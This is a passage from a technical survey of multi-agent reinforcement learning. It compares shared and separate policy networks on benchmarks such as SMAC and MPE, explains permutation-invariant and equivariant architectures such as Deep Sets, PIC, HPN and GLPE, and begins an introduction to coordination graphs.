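The theorem is about what a shared policy can represent, and it does not show that training will find the optimal policy, or find it quickly. The policy in step 2 is in effect n separate policies selected by ID, so an algorithm that learned each one separately would gain nothing from sharing. The network must also be large enough to represent all n behaviours.

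The same argument covers agents with different sensors or actions, once their inputs and outputs have the same length. Terry and colleagues pad the shorter observations and action sets to a common size, and each agent ignores the actions it does not have. The input also needs an ID or a type label, because padding can make different agents' observations identical. If one robot reads two sensors and another reads three, the readings (3,5) padded with a zero look the same as (3,5,0).

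In *Specializing Communication in Heterogeneous Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning using Agent Class Information*, Meneghetti and Bianchi (2021) show how this works on SMAC, where a Medivac heals allies and other units attack enemies. Their network produces a value for every action that any unit type has. Each unit ignores the values for actions it can't take, and those values don't count toward the training error. They report that this padded, shared version trained faster than their previous design, which had separate input and output modules for each unit type.

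Adding an ID to each agent's input breaks exact equivariance under a physical exchange of agents. If drones 1 and 2 swap positions but keep their IDs, the network receives "at (4,0), ID 1" where it previously received "at (4,0), ID 2", and it may respond differently. The map is still equivariant under relabelling, when the ID moves with the rest of the entry. In the counting example, the three drones now present 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 different inputs, as many as with separate networks, so any saving has to come from the network's tendency to respond similarly to similar inputs. Training can bring the vectors wᵢ close together, but it is not guaranteed to.

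How much an ID matters depends on the task. SMAC observations include the unit's own characteristics by default, and *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes these as one way for a shared network to tell shooting units from melee units. When a unit dies, Yu and colleagues replace the critic's input for it with zeros. On a map with mixed unit types, keeping the unit's ID alongside the zeros gave better results than leaving it out.

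When the observations are images, the ID has to be added to the image, and the way this is done also matters. Terry and colleagues compared several methods in five video games. In Prospector, the three best configurations all used a binary code and scored between 29 and 40, while the best configuration with any other method scored 12. In Entombed Cooperative, the ten best configurations used four different methods and all scored between 3.6 and 6.3. The search chose the ID method together with the learning rate and similar settings, so these gaps partly reflect the other settings. In Pong, the best configuration averaged −18.5, where −21 means losing every point, so little can be concluded from the comparison there.

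### Shared against separate networks

The early evidence for sharing came mostly from comparisons with a central controller. Gupta and colleagues compared three ways to train a team: a central policy that sees all observations, a separate policy for each agent, and a shared policy. In their first task, eight pursuers chased 30 evaders on a 16 × 16 grid, and each capture took four pursuers. In the second, 16 swimmers hunted for food, and each catch took at least eight of them. In the third, three two-legged walkers carried a long package. Shared and separate policies both beat the central one on these tasks. Gupta and colleagues used sharing for the rest of their work because it scaled best. Their largest test had 200 pursuers, and at least 16 had to occupy one cell to make a capture. A plain network did poorly there, but a convolutional network, which treats the surroundings as an image,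 learned to cooperate.

In an earlier version of their paper, Terry and colleagues made the direct comparison more broadly, applying 11 single-agent algorithms to the same three kinds of task, once with a shared network and once with fully independent learners. Every algorithm did worse with independent learners. In that version they also reported up to 44 times more reward in 16% as many episodes, but this figure compares newer algorithms with older ones, all with shared parameters.

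The clearest numbers come from Yu and colleagues, who trained MAPPO on ten SMAC maps, both with one shared actor and critic and with a separate pair for each unit. The table shows the median win rate in percent over six runs. Maps are named after the units in them, so "5m vs 6m" is five marines against six.

| Map | Own team | Shared | Separate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | mixed | 100.0 | 99.1 | 0.9 |
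| 2s3z | mixed | 100.0 | 99.1 | 0.9 |
| 3s vs 5z | one type | 100.0 | 93.8 | 6.2 |
| 3s5z | mixed | 96.9 | 80.4 | 16.5 |
| corridor | one type | 100.0 | 82.2 | 17.8 |
| 10m vs 11m | one type | 96.9 | 78.4 | 18.5 |
| 5m vs 6m | one type | 89.1 | 44.4 | 44.7 |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | mixed | 84.4 | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| 6h vs 8z | one type | 88.3 | 11.4 | 76.9 |
| MMM2 | mixed | 90.6 | 13.0 | 77.6 |

Parameter sharing made almost no difference on the two easiest maps, where both versions win nearly every battle, but it decided the outcome on the hardest. The result for 3s5z vs 3s6z is the least certain, because the shared version's win rate had a standard deviation of 34 points across runs.

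The split by team type is more surprising, with an average gain of 33 points for teams of one unit type and 29 for mixed teams. Yu and colleagues call all of these teams homogeneous because the units' observations and actions have the same format, but a Medivac and a marine are not interchangeable, since their actions have different effects. If the gain came only from the symmetry of identical agents, it should be much smaller on the mixed maps. More likely, units of different types still have much in common to learn, such as when to retreat and which enemy to attack.

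*Off-Policy Correction* found more mixed results on the same benchmark with a different algorithm. Separate networks learned much faster than a shared actor on easier maps, including 3s5z, but failed completely on the hardest ones. The two studies agree about hard maps, but on 3s5z Yu and colleagues saw separate networks finish 16 points behind, so the algorithm and its settings matter as well as the map.

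More recent work has found tasks where separate networks outperform a shared one. *Prism* (2026) compared full sharing with no sharing on multi-agent MuJoCo, in which each agent controls some of the joints of a simulated robot. In one task, one agent moves a running robot's front leg and another moves its hind leg. All agents receive the same global observation, so a shared network without an ID would have to apply the same policy to both legs. Separate networks did better there. The paper also describes SMACv2 and a food-gathering game as tasks where the best strategy is largely the same for every agent, so a shared policy's faster learning matters more.

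The loss from sharing a policy is not always large. In *CocoRNA* (2026), several agents each design part of an RNA molecule. Over six runs per version, separate policies slightly outperformed a shared one. The paper suggests that each agent needs a specialised policy for its part of the problem, and that data from the other agents interferes with learning it. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses no sharing, full sharing, and full sharing with an agent ID as baselines for methods that decide during training which agents should share.

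### Where the gain comes from

Parameter sharing lets each weight learn from more data, reduces the team's total number of weights, and makes the agents' policies change together. These possible explanations for its effects lead to different predictions, and some have stronger evidence than others.

Parameter sharing gives each weight more training data, because the shared network receives n transitions for every environment step, one from each agent. *Per-Shipment Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intermodal Freight Routing Under Hurricane Disruption* (2026), in which each freight hub is an agent, describes this as an n-fold increase in useful transitions without extra simulation. The increase in information is smaller, because the agents share an episode and a reward. If the agents' gradient terms have equal variance and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n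 terms is (1 + (n−1)ρ)/n times that of one term. With ten agents and ρ = 0.5, this factor is 0.55, so averaging the ten terms reduces variance less than averaging two independent ones would.

The extra data may still have a large effect if it lifts the batch over a threshold. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO usually performs poorly below a critical batch size and gains little from more data per update above it. They set the batch in environment steps, so with ten units, each separate network gets a tenth of the entries that a shared network gets. Part of the gap on the hard maps could therefore be due to batch size. Giving separate networks ten times as many steps per update might close it, but would take ten times as much simulation.

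*Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) separates the effects of sharing data and sharing weights more directly. Its method, SEAC, gives each agent its own network but trains every network on the experience of all agents. Because agent 1's network assigns different probabilities to agent 2's actions than agent 2's network does, SEAC reweights that experience by the ratio of the two probabilities. SEAC generally learned faster and reached higher returns than both independent learners, which have just as many weights but train only on their own data, and a single shared network, which trains on all the data but has fewer weights. Pooling data therefore improved learning without any reduction in weights, and the agents could still learn different policies. However, SEAC requires more computation, because each of the n networks processes n streams of experience.

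Sharing parameters leaves fewer weights to train, and in statistical learning theory, a smaller set of possible policies needs less data to search. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) applies this to teams by giving each agent's trainable part an effective dimension. The error bound grows with the sum of these dimensions when the agents' subtasks depend on one another, and with the largest when they are independent. Sharing can only lower these quantities. For ten identical networks, full sharing would cut the sum by a factor of ten. The paper notes that this changes the constant factors but not its main conclusions.

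The experiments give this explanation less support. The separate networks in *Off-Policy Correction* had several times as many weights in total as the shared one and still learned faster on easy maps. SEAC's advantage over a single shared network is similar evidence. A clean test would hold the total number of weights fixed, but few comparisons do. *Prism* did so in a second round of tests, adjusting network widths so that every method had as many weights as the unshared version, or half as many.

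From one drone's point of view, the other drones are part of the environment, so the environment changes whenever they learn. Terry and colleagues argue that parameter sharing removes much of this nonstationarity. In their model, each agent needs a certain amount of information about its teammates, and some of what it knows becomes outdated whenever they learn. A coefficient K between 0 and 1 sets how fast information passes between agents. With their illustrative values for three agents that depend mostly on one another, the formula gives a minimum of about 700 learning steps at K = 0.01, 67 at K = 0.1 and 1.5 at K = 1. They assign K = 1 to parameter sharing, arguing that agents with the same network always have up-to-date information about one another.

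That last step is an assumption about what sharing does, and the formula is only a lower bound. It shows that learning is slow when K is small, but not that it is fast when K is 1. Sharing also does not stop the teammates from changing. Every update to θ alters the behaviour of all the drones, so each drone's best response may change as well. Gupta and colleagues compared several algorithms, all with shared parameters, and found that those that learn from stored experience did worse than a policy-gradient method that uses only fresh data. They suspect that the stored experience was outdated because the other agents had changed.

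A shared network can spread instability. Le and Ta (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, study algorithms such as HAPPO, in which agents update one after another. Each agent weights its data by how much the agents before it just changed their policies. The weight is the product of one factor per earlier agent, so it can become extremely noisy. In a simple game they construct, where the team wins if at least half of its members choose action 1, the tenth agent's expected weight under the updated policies is at least 1.5⁹/2, or about 19. They propose capping the product at 1.

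Le and Ta tested this on SMAC with and without sharing. With separate networks, HAPPO was unstable on a map with 27 marines, but the capped version was not. MAPPO did slightly better than the capped version there, but worse on 3s5z vs 3s6z, where the team is mixed. With one shared network, on the maps 8m vs 9m, MMM2 and 6h vs 8z, HAPPO's results varied the most between runs, and some of its MMM2 runs never converged. The capped version stayed stable on all three maps. The two sets of runs use different maps, so they do not measure the effect of sharing. Le and Ta's explanation is that a bad update to a shared network harms every agent at once, whereas a bad update to a separate network harms only the agent that uses it.

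## Networks that ignore the order in which agents are listed

Even a shared network's output depends on the order in which an agent's teammates appear in its input, as the example of drone 3 showed. This happens because the first layer of a standard fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), has separate weights for each input slot. An MLP therefore has to learn from data that every ordering of the same teammates describes the same situation.

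The problem is worst for central critics, because they take in the whole team at once. In MADDPG, a common actor-critic method, the critic receives all the agents' observations and actions joined end to end. Liu, Yeh and Schwing (2019) point out in *PIC* that such a critic can give 24 different values to one situation with four identical agents, depending on the order in which they are listed.

### Training on shuffled copies

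The simplest remedy changes the training data, not the network's architecture. For each stored transition, the algorithm generates extra copies with the agents in random orders and trains the network to give every copy the same value.

If the agents in an observation are reordered, any actions that refer to them by number must be reordered to match. In SMAC, a unit's observation lists its allies and enemies, and its actions include "attack enemy 1", "attack enemy 2" and so on. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Multiagent State Space*, Hao, Mao and colleagues (2022) therefore apply the same permutation to the enemies, the attack actions and the list of currently legal attacks. Otherwise, a shuffled copy would record an attack on the wrong enemy.

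Shuffling has helped little in practice. Liu and colleagues trained MADDPG on four MPE tasks with 3 to 200 agents. Shuffled copies raised the final reward in 9 of the 20 combinations of task and team size and lowered it in the other 11. *Boosting Multiagent Reinforcement Learning via Permutation Invariant and Permutation Equivariant Networks* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2023) added shuffled copies to QMIX on SMAC. QMIX uses a mixing network to combine each agent's action values into a team value that never falls when one agent's value rises. The copies improved the win rate on 3s5z vs 3s6z, where the extra training updates may have helped, but learning collapsed on the other three maps.

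Ten agents can be listed in millions of orders, so training on a few randomly reordered copies of each transition covers almost none of them. The network becomes only approximately invariant to order, and it uses some of its capacity and training time to learn that invariance. The alternative is a network that is invariant whatever its weights are.

### Deep Sets

The standard construction is Deep Sets, which Zaheer and colleagues published in 2017:

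f(X) = ρ( Σᵢ φ(xᵢ) ).

The network applies the same function φ to each agent's features to produce a vector, called an embedding. It adds up the embeddings and passes the total to a second function, ρ. Because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, the resulting function f is permutation invariant. In practice, φ and ρ are small neural networks, and a mean or a maximum can replace the sum.

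Suppose two agents have one number each, and the value of the situation is the product x₁x₂. A network can compute this value by embedding each number as φ(x) = (x, x²), adding the embeddings, and applying ρ(u,v) = (u² − v)/2 to the sum. For x = (3,5), the embeddings are (3,9) and (5,25), their sum is (8,34), and ρ gives (64 − 34)/2 = 15. The input (5,3) gives the same sum and the same answer. The input (4,4) gives the sum (8,32) and the answer 16.

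The choice of φ determines what information the sum keeps. With φ(x) = x, the inputs (3,5) and (4,4) both produce the sum 8, so every ρ gives the same output for both. A network that pools shared embeddings cannot recover information lost in the sum.

The sum loses only the agents' order if the embedding is wide enough. For three agents with one number each, the sums of x, x² and x³ determine the three numbers up to their order. Wagstaff and colleagues proved in 2019 that if φ and ρ are continuous, an embedding needs at least n dimensions to represent every continuous invariant function of n numbers exactly. A 64-unit embedding therefore can't represent every such function for a team of 100, though the functions that matter in a given task may be much simpler.

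### PIC: an order-free critic

Liu and colleagues replaced MADDPG's critic with a graph network, the permutation invariant critic (PIC). Each agent is a node, and its starting vector hᵢ is its observation joined with its action. One layer computes

hᵢ' = ReLU( (1/N) Σ_{j≠i} hⱼ W_other + hᵢ W_self ),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Every agent uses the same two weight matrices, so reordering the agents reorders the vectors in the same way. After two such layers, the critic takes the largest value in each column across all agents, which removes the order, and a final layer turns the result into a single value. For mixed teams, each agent's input also includes a short learned vector that marks its group, such as small and fast or big and slow.

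Both critics had 128 units per layer, and the actors were ordinary MLPs. The table shows the results for Cooperative Navigation, averaged over five runs. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Agents | MLP critic | PIC | Reduction in the loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −363 | −356 | 2% | 0.19 |
| 6 | −3,943 | −3,383 | 14% | 0.00004 |
| 15 | −6,490 | −1,999 | 69% | 0.00003 |
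| 30 | −20,722 | −11,363 | 45% | 0.02 |
| 100 | −128,100 | −71,495 | 44% | 0.003 |
| 200 | −502,349 | −436,215 | 13% | 0.05 |

Liu and colleagues report a gain over MADDPG of 15% to 50% across all tasks, but individual results vary more widely. With three agents, the difference could be due to chance. This is expected, since three agents can be listed in only six orders and symmetry can therefore save at most a factor of 6. In a task where 100 predators chase prey, the reward rose about fivefold, from 19,894 to 99,391.

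Network size complicates the comparison. With eight agents, the MLP and PIC critics have similar numbers of weights, 44,000 and 40,000. With 100 agents, the MLP has 413,000 and PIC only 46,000, because an MLP's first layer grows with the length of its input. Li and colleagues instead fixed the number of weights in their MF-PPO experiments, which leaves the MLP with very small hidden layers. In a large team, the MLP critic is therefore either much bigger or much narrower than the order-free one, so neither comparison isolates the effect of ignoring agent order.

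Liu and colleagues also tested critics in which each node receives input from only its 2 or 6 nearest agents. These critics still ignore the order of the agents but can combine less information. In navigation with 15 agents, the best policy scored −2,162 with 2 neighbours and −1,977 with all agents, compared with −6,394 for the MLP critic, so the restricted critic kept almost all of the gain. In the predator task, the best policy scored 3,014 with 2 neighbours, 3,163 with 6 and 10,239 with all agents. The MLP critic, which receives input from every agent, scored 4,416, better than either restricted critic.

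### DPN and HPN: attack scores that follow their targets

A critic returns one number, but a policy returns a score for each action, and changing the input order should affect some scores differently from others. Suppose a marine in SMAC has a nearly dead enemy in slot 1 and a healthy one in slot 2. Its best action is "attack enemy 1". If the enemies swap slots, the best action becomes "attack enemy 2", so the attack scores must be permutation equivariant, meaning that they swap too. The score for "move north" must be permutation invariant, meaning that it stays the same, because the battlefield has not changed.

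An order-invariant input layer alone gives incorrect scores for actions that target a particular enemy. Hao and colleagues prove that if the first layer is invariant to input order, everything computed from its output is also invariant. Reordering the enemies then leaves the score for "attack enemy 1" unchanged, although the action now has a different target. The output layer needs each enemy's features as an additional input.

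Let oⱼ be the features of the j-th entity in an agent's observation. An ordinary first layer and an ordinary output layer compute

z = Σⱼ oⱼWⱼ and Q(attack j) = h·Uⱼ.

The middle of the network turns z into a vector h, usually with a recurrent memory. The weights Wⱼ and Uⱼ belong to slot j, so the network is sensitive to order. Hao and colleagues propose two ways to attach the weights to the entity instead.

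The dynamic permutation network (DPN) keeps a fixed collection of weight matrices and uses a small selection network to choose one for each entity from that entity's features. If k(o) is the index of the chosen input matrix and l(o) that of the chosen output weights, then

z = Σⱼ oⱼW_k(oⱼ) and Q(attack j) = h·U_l(oⱼ).

A hard choice between matrices has no useful gradient, so during training the algorithm applies the gradient as if the choice had been smooth.

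The hyper policy network (HPN) removes the fixed collection. Two small networks, H_in and H_out, generate new weights for each entity from its features:

z = Σⱼ oⱼH_in(oⱼ) and Q(attack j) = h·H_out(oⱼ).

A hypernetwork is a network that produces the weights of another network. Reordering the entities does not change the sum z, so h and the move scores stay the same. Each attack score depends on h and the features of its own target, so reordering the targets reorders the attack scores in the same way.

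The input layer of HPN is a Deep Sets layer with a more flexible φ, because oⱼH_in(oⱼ) depends only on oⱼ and is the same function in every slot. The same holds for DPN, whose φ applies one of several matrices. Hao and colleagues, however, contrast these "non-shared" modules with the shared embedding of Deep Sets.

Their smallest experiment illustrates the difference. Two agents each have a whole number from 1 to 30, and the network must learn the product x₁x₂. The mean squared errors after training were:

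| Network | Error |
|---|---|
| MLP with shuffled copies | 1,495.6 |
| Deep Sets | 1,401.2 |
| DPN | 119.5 |
| Attention with pooling | 49.1 |
| HPN | 6.3 |
| Separate weights for each of the 30 numbers | 0.4 |

A linear embedding φ would explain the first two errors. If φ is a single weight matrix, which is how Hao and colleagues describe the Deep Sets approach, the network receives only x₁ + x₂. The best possible prediction from the sum has a mean squared error of about 1,492 over all 900 pairs. Both networks ended close to that figure, which suggests that they learned little beyond a function of the sum. The slightly lower error for Deep Sets could come from measuring it on a sample of pairs. The test shows that a linear φ is too weak for this problem, but Deep Sets can solve it exactly with φ(x) = (x, x²).

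The main experiments used eight SMAC maps rated hard or super hard, with five runs of ten million steps each. Hao and colleagues added HPN to tuned versions of QMIX and of VDN, a simpler method that adds up the agents' action values. HPN-QMIX reached a median win rate of 100% on almost all the maps, including 5m vs 6m, 3s5z vs 3s6z and 6h vs 8z. In Yu and colleagues' runs, MAPPO with shared parameters stayed below 90% on those three maps. On 5m vs 6m, both HPN versions reached 80% in about a quarter of the steps that the tuned QMIX and VDN needed without it. HPN also improved MAPPO and QPLEX, a more expressive relative of QMIX.

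SMAC has since proved a weak test. Its battles start in much the same way every time, and on many maps a policy that receives only the time step as input can win some battles. SMACv2 randomises the starting positions and unit types. Hao and colleagues tested HPN-VDN on SMACv2 in one scenario for each of StarCraft's three races, and it learned faster than plain VDN and performed better by the end of training. They kept the older circular field of view, which makes the task easier than the full benchmark.

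In Google Research Football, a simulated football game, a player can choose to pass but can't choose the receiver. HPN therefore computes equivariant pass scores, one for each teammate, and keeps the highest, so the final score doesn't depend on the order in which teammates are listed. In two attacking drills, HPN-QMIX won more often than CDS-QMIX, which was among the strongest methods on this benchmark at the time.

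### Attention without position labels

Attention is another way to pool. The acting agent's embedding produces a query vector q, and each entity j produces a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The output is a weighted average of the values:

Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(q·kₗ/√d),

and d is the length of the keys. Reordering the entities reorders the terms of both sums and changes neither. Language models add a label for each word's position because word order matters in a sentence. Leaving the labels out makes attention order-free.

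*SPECTra* (Park, Seong and Ko, 2025) uses one attention query per agent, taken from the agent's own embedding. With 20 entities, this needs 20 attention scores, compared with 400 in full self-attention, where every entity has a query. As in HPN, the score for an action aimed at an entity depends on that entity's features, through an inner product with the agent's hidden state. The environment must provide observations that split cleanly into entities, with the agent's own features in a fixed place and a mask to hide entities that are out of sight.

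Park and colleagues object that HPN's plain sum can't focus on particular entities. This is partly right. HPN can shrink the contribution of a distant enemy, because distance is among that enemy's features, but it can't weigh one enemy against another before adding them up. Attention can, because the denominator of αⱼ includes every entity. For a given query, though, attention's output is a ratio of two sums over entities, which also has the Deep Sets form. Attention therefore makes functions that weigh entities against each other easier to learn, but it doesn't expand what the form can express.

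Park and colleagues' second objection is that HPN-QMIX still depends on the order of the agents during training. Each agent's policy ignores the order, but the estimate of the team's value does not, because QMIX's mixing network is an MLP whose input includes the global state, which lists the agents in a fixed order. HPN-VDN avoids this because it only adds the agents' values. Park and colleagues build the mixing network from order-free attention as well, and report better learning than HPN and UPDeT, an earlier transformer design, on SMACv2 and Google Research Football.

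Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2024), in *Addressing Permutation Challenges in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use attention to correct for the order of the input. Their first version matches each observation to the order at the start of the episode and passes the result to an ordinary network. This keeps the input consistent within an episode, but the output still depends on the order in which the first observation lists the agents. The matching also gets worse over time, as the first observation becomes less useful for ordering the current one. The second version, which uses attention to realign the network's weights with the current entities, performed better. On SMAC, their method had a higher win rate than the alternatives, which included PIC, HPN and Deep Sets, in 68% of test evaluations.

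Graph attention also lets the entities exchange information before an agent chooses an action. *HGAP* (Lin and Lee, 2024) treats everything an agent observes as nodes of a graph, so the representation of one enemy can depend on which others are near it. Its hyper graphical attention policy network is permutation invariant and permutation equivariant.

### GLPE: one order-free policy for the whole team

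All the policies so far run separately on each agent. Xu, Bollig and colleagues (2025), in *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a single policy that receives all the observations and returns all the actions, during training and afterwards. Its building block is the global-local permutation equivariant (GLPE) layer:

f(x)ᵢ = v(xᵢ) + tanh( w(mean(x)) ).

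Here v and w are single linear layers that all agents share. The first term is specific to agent i, and the second is the same for everyone. The tanh function keeps the shared term between −1 and 1 so that it does not dominate the agent's own information. For example, suppose three agents have the features 1, 2 and 6, v doubles its input, and w divides its input by 3. The mean is 3, the shared term is tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, and the outputs are 2.76, 4.76 and 12.76. If the first and last agents swap places, the outputs become 12.76, 4.76 and 2.76.

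The layer simplifies a general result. For any equivariant f, the output for agent i depends only on its own input and the unordered collection of all inputs. The universal version would need a separate pair of functions ρ and φ for each possible input xᵢ, which is impractical, so Xu and colleagues share one pair and let xᵢ enter only as an added term. They acknowledge that this simplified version can't approximate every equivariant function. For example, in a single layer, the difference between two agents' outputs never depends on a third agent. Stacking layers with nonlinear functions between them relaxes this restriction.

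They replaced the separate agent networks in existing algorithms with GLPE networks and kept the rest of the training method. The table shows the final results of the best policies over five runs. SMAC figures are win rates in percent. Spread is the MPE name for Cooperative Navigation, and RWARE rewards are the number of shelves delivered.

| Task | QMIX | QMIX with GLPE | QPLEX | QPLEX with GLPE |
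|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC 6h vs 8z | 42.8 | 61.3 | 0.0 | 57.5 |
| SMAC 3s5z vs 3s6z | 65.9 | 75.9 | 77.5 | 84.4 |
| SMAC 27m vs 30m | 99.4 | 97.8 | 99.4 | 97.5 |
| SMAC corridor | 93.1 | 98.1 | 82.5 | 96.3 |
| Spread, 4 agents | −833 | −733 | −893 | −725 |
| Spread, 5 agents | −1,732 | −1,404 | −1,694 | −1,392 |
| Spread, 8 agents | −6,425 | −5,992 | −6,424 | −5,466 |
| RWARE tiny, hard, 4 agents | 21.5 | 27.4 | 23.2 | 44.6 |
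| RWARE small, hard, 4 agents | 3.6 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 16.5 |

GLPE improved every result except on 27m vs 30m, where the original methods already won nearly every battle. Xu and colleagues report an improvement of over 200% for QPLEX on the tiny warehouse map, but the best policies improved from 23.2 to 44.6, or 92%. The overhead is moderate. A GLPE network has at most twice as many weights as the separate version, and training on SMAC took 7% to 22% longer.

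Much of this gain may come from the extra information the GLPE policy receives. In RWARE each robot sees only the squares around it. In Spread, Xu and colleagues removed teammates from the observations, so the original policies had no information about their positions. The GLPE policy receives all agents' observations at every step, which would help even a policy with no symmetry.

GLPE's equivariance also covers only the list of agents' observations. Each SMAC observation still lists allies and enemies by index, so swapping two units changes the observations of all the others, as it did for drone 3. Swapping two enemies does not necessarily swap the scores for attacking them. This may be why the QMIX version with GLPE won only 61% of games on 6h vs 8z, while Hao and colleagues report near-perfect results there for HPN-QMIX, whose units act on local information. The two scores are not strictly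 comparable because one is a mean and the other a median. The agents in these experiments also had IDs, which weaken the symmetry further.

### Symmetry or a better network?

HPN has more weights than the QMIX network it replaces, about 73,000 against 30,000 on 5m vs 6m. To test whether size explained HPN's gain, Hao and colleagues trained a larger QMIX with 110,000 weights. On 5m vs 6m and 3s5z vs 3s6z, it did no better than the small one, and sometimes worse. Enlarging VDN helped on 3s5z vs 3s6z and 6h vs 8z, but the larger VDN still did worse than HPN-VDN on every map tested, so size alone does not explain the gain.

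Symmetry alone does not reliably improve performance. Sorting the entities by type and then by distance from the agent makes the input independent of the numbering, apart from ties, and adds no weights. In tests by Hao and colleagues, this slightly improved QMIX and VDN on 5m vs 6m and 3s5z vs 3s6z but reduced their win rates on 8m vs 9m and 6h vs 8z. The problem is that sorting is not smooth. When one enemy moves slightly farther away than another, the two swap slots, and the network suddenly multiplies their features by different weights.

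QMIX with a Deep Sets input layer performed worse than plain QMIX, and so did QMIX with a graph network like PIC's. Hao and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of a shared embedding, which is probably part of the reason. With one weight matrix for all enemies, the network receives only their summed features, so a weak enemy on the left and a strong one on the right produce the same input as the reverse.

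But both variants also kept the ordinary output layer, so reordering the targets in the input could not reorder their attack scores to match. When Hao and colleagues gave the Deep Sets version HPN's equivariant output layer, it overtook plain QMIX, and it improved further when they replaced its input layer with HPN's too. This also explains why PIC's order-free critic helped in MPE while a similar graph network hurt performance in SMAC. MPE agents only move, and a critic has only one output, so neither needs equivariant outputs.

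Besides enforcing symmetry, the output layer feeds each enemy's features directly into the score for attacking that enemy, a connection that plain QMIX has to learn separately for each slot. The Action Semantics Network, an earlier design, also builds in this connection without aiming for permutation equivariance, and it too beat plain QMIX. Giving HPN's hypernetworks the slot number as an extra input could separate the two effects, because it would break the symmetry while leaving the network's size and the connection almost unchanged.

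The cleanest evidence that symmetry itself helps comes from a small test by Xu and colleagues on Spread. They compared two central policies, one an MLP and the other built from GLPE layers. Both received the same observations, had three layers of the same width and were trained with QMIX. With four agents, the networks were almost the same size, at 10,900 and 11,650 weights, and the GLPE policy earned more reward. It also did better with five agents, where it was slightly smaller than the MLP, and with eight, where it had 13,190 weights to the MLP's 23,720. The GLPE policy therefore had no meaningful advantage in size. Unlike the MLP, it shared weights across agents, which combines the effect of parameter sharing with that of an order-free summary of the team.

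## Coordination graphs: sharing payoffs between pairs of agents

Many of the order-free networks above feed into VDN or QMIX, which build the team's value from one number per agent. Each number depends only on that agent's own action, so neither method can fully represent a reward that two agents earn only by acting together. A coordination graph adds a value for each pair of agents. With n agents there can be up to n(n−1)/2 pairs, so sharing weights matters even more than it does for single agents.

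### Why single-agent values fall short

*Value factorisation* means building the joint action value from smaller functions that are easier to learn and to maximise. VDN uses a plain sum,

Q(h,a) = f₁(a₁|h₁) + f₂(a₂|h₂) + … + fₙ(aₙ|hₙ),

where hᵢ is agent i's history and fᵢ is its *utility*. QMIX replaces the sum with its non-decreasing mixing network, whose weights depend on the global state. In both methods, each agent maximises its own utility, and the separate choices together maximise the team value. This avoids a search through the joint actions, of which eight agents with six actions each have about 1.7 million.

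Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2020), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, illustrate the drawback with two hunters who have cornered a dangerous prey. Suppose the team earns 10 if both try to catch it and loses 2 if only one does:

| | Hunter 2 catches | Hunter 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1 catches | 10 | −2 |
| Hunter 1 holds back | −2 | 0 |

No sum of per-agent utilities reproduces this table. Under VDN, the two cells on each diagonal would add up to the same total, f₁(catch) + f₁(hold) + f₂(catch) + f₂(hold), but here the totals are 10 + 0 = 10 and −2 − 2 = −4. QMIX can't reproduce the table either, because with a non-decreasing mixing network hunter 1's better action must be the same whatever hunter 2 does. Here, hunter 1 raises the payoff by 12 by catching if hunter 2 catches, but lowers it by 2 if hunter 2 holds back.

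The hunters don't need the exact table to act well, because any utilities that rank catching above holding back would make both of them catch. Such utilities are hard to learn while the partner is still exploring. If hunter 2 catches with probability q, hunter 1 earns 12q − 2 on average by catching and −2q by holding back, so catching has the higher average only if q is above 1/7. When the hunters explore independently, the best-fitting sum of utilities ranks each hunter's actions by these averages.

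Most value-based methods explore with an ε-greedy rule, which picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action that currently looks best. Suppose each hunter has six actions and hunter 2 currently prefers something other than catching. With ε = 0.5, q is 1/12, so catching averages −1 and holding back averages −0.17. Hunter 1 learns to hold back, which makes catching look worse to hunter 2 as well. By the time ε reaches 0.05, catching averages −1.9 and neither hunter has any reason to try it. This failure is called *relative overgeneralisation*. The best joint action looks bad because each agent averages over partners who don't cooperate.

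If both hunters had come to prefer catching early in training, q would have been high and they would have kept catching, so the outcome can depend on chance events in that period. Without a penalty, catching averages 10q and holding back averages 0, so the hunters have no reason to hold back. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) describes a line of work that attributes the failure to simple exploration rules such as ε-greedy. Representation also contributes, because a method with a separate value for "both catch" doesn't have to average that outcome with the failures.

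### Utilities on nodes, payoffs on edges

Guestrin and colleagues introduced coordination graphs in 2002. Each agent is a node with a utility, and each edge {i,j} carries a *payoff* function over the joint actions of the two agents it connects. The team's value is

Q(h,a) = (1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ(aᵢ|hᵢ) + (1/|E|) Σ_{i,j} fᵢⱼ(aᵢ,aⱼ|hᵢ,hⱼ),

where the second sum runs over the |E| edges. A graph with no edges gives VDN, up to scaling. A complete graph connects every pair, so eight agents have 28 edges. For the two hunters, one edge can hold the whole payoff table, and both utilities can be zero.

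With payoffs, an agent can no longer choose its best action alone, because that action depends on its neighbours' choices, which depend on their own neighbours. The *max-plus* algorithm, also called max-sum, solves this by passing messages along the edges. The message from agent i to agent j lists, for each action of j, the best total that i's side of the graph can achieve:

μᵢⱼ(aⱼ) = max over aᵢ of [ fᵢ(aᵢ) + fᵢⱼ(aᵢ,aⱼ) + Σ_{k≠j} μₖᵢ(aᵢ) ].

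The last sum covers i's other neighbours. It leaves out the message from j, which would otherwise count j's own side twice.

Take a chain of three hunters, 1 – 2 – 3. Hunter 1 stands by a prey on the left and hunter 3 by a prey on the right, and each can catch or hold back. Hunter 2 stands between them and can go left or right to help. Ignoring the averaging fractions, the payoffs on the two edges are:

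| | Hunter 2 goes left | Hunter 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1 catches | 10 | −2 |
| Hunter 1 holds back | −2 | 0 |
| Hunter 3 catches | −2 | 6 |
| Hunter 3 holds back | 0 | −2 |

Hunter 2 also has a utility of 3 for going right, and all other utilities are zero. The messages are then:

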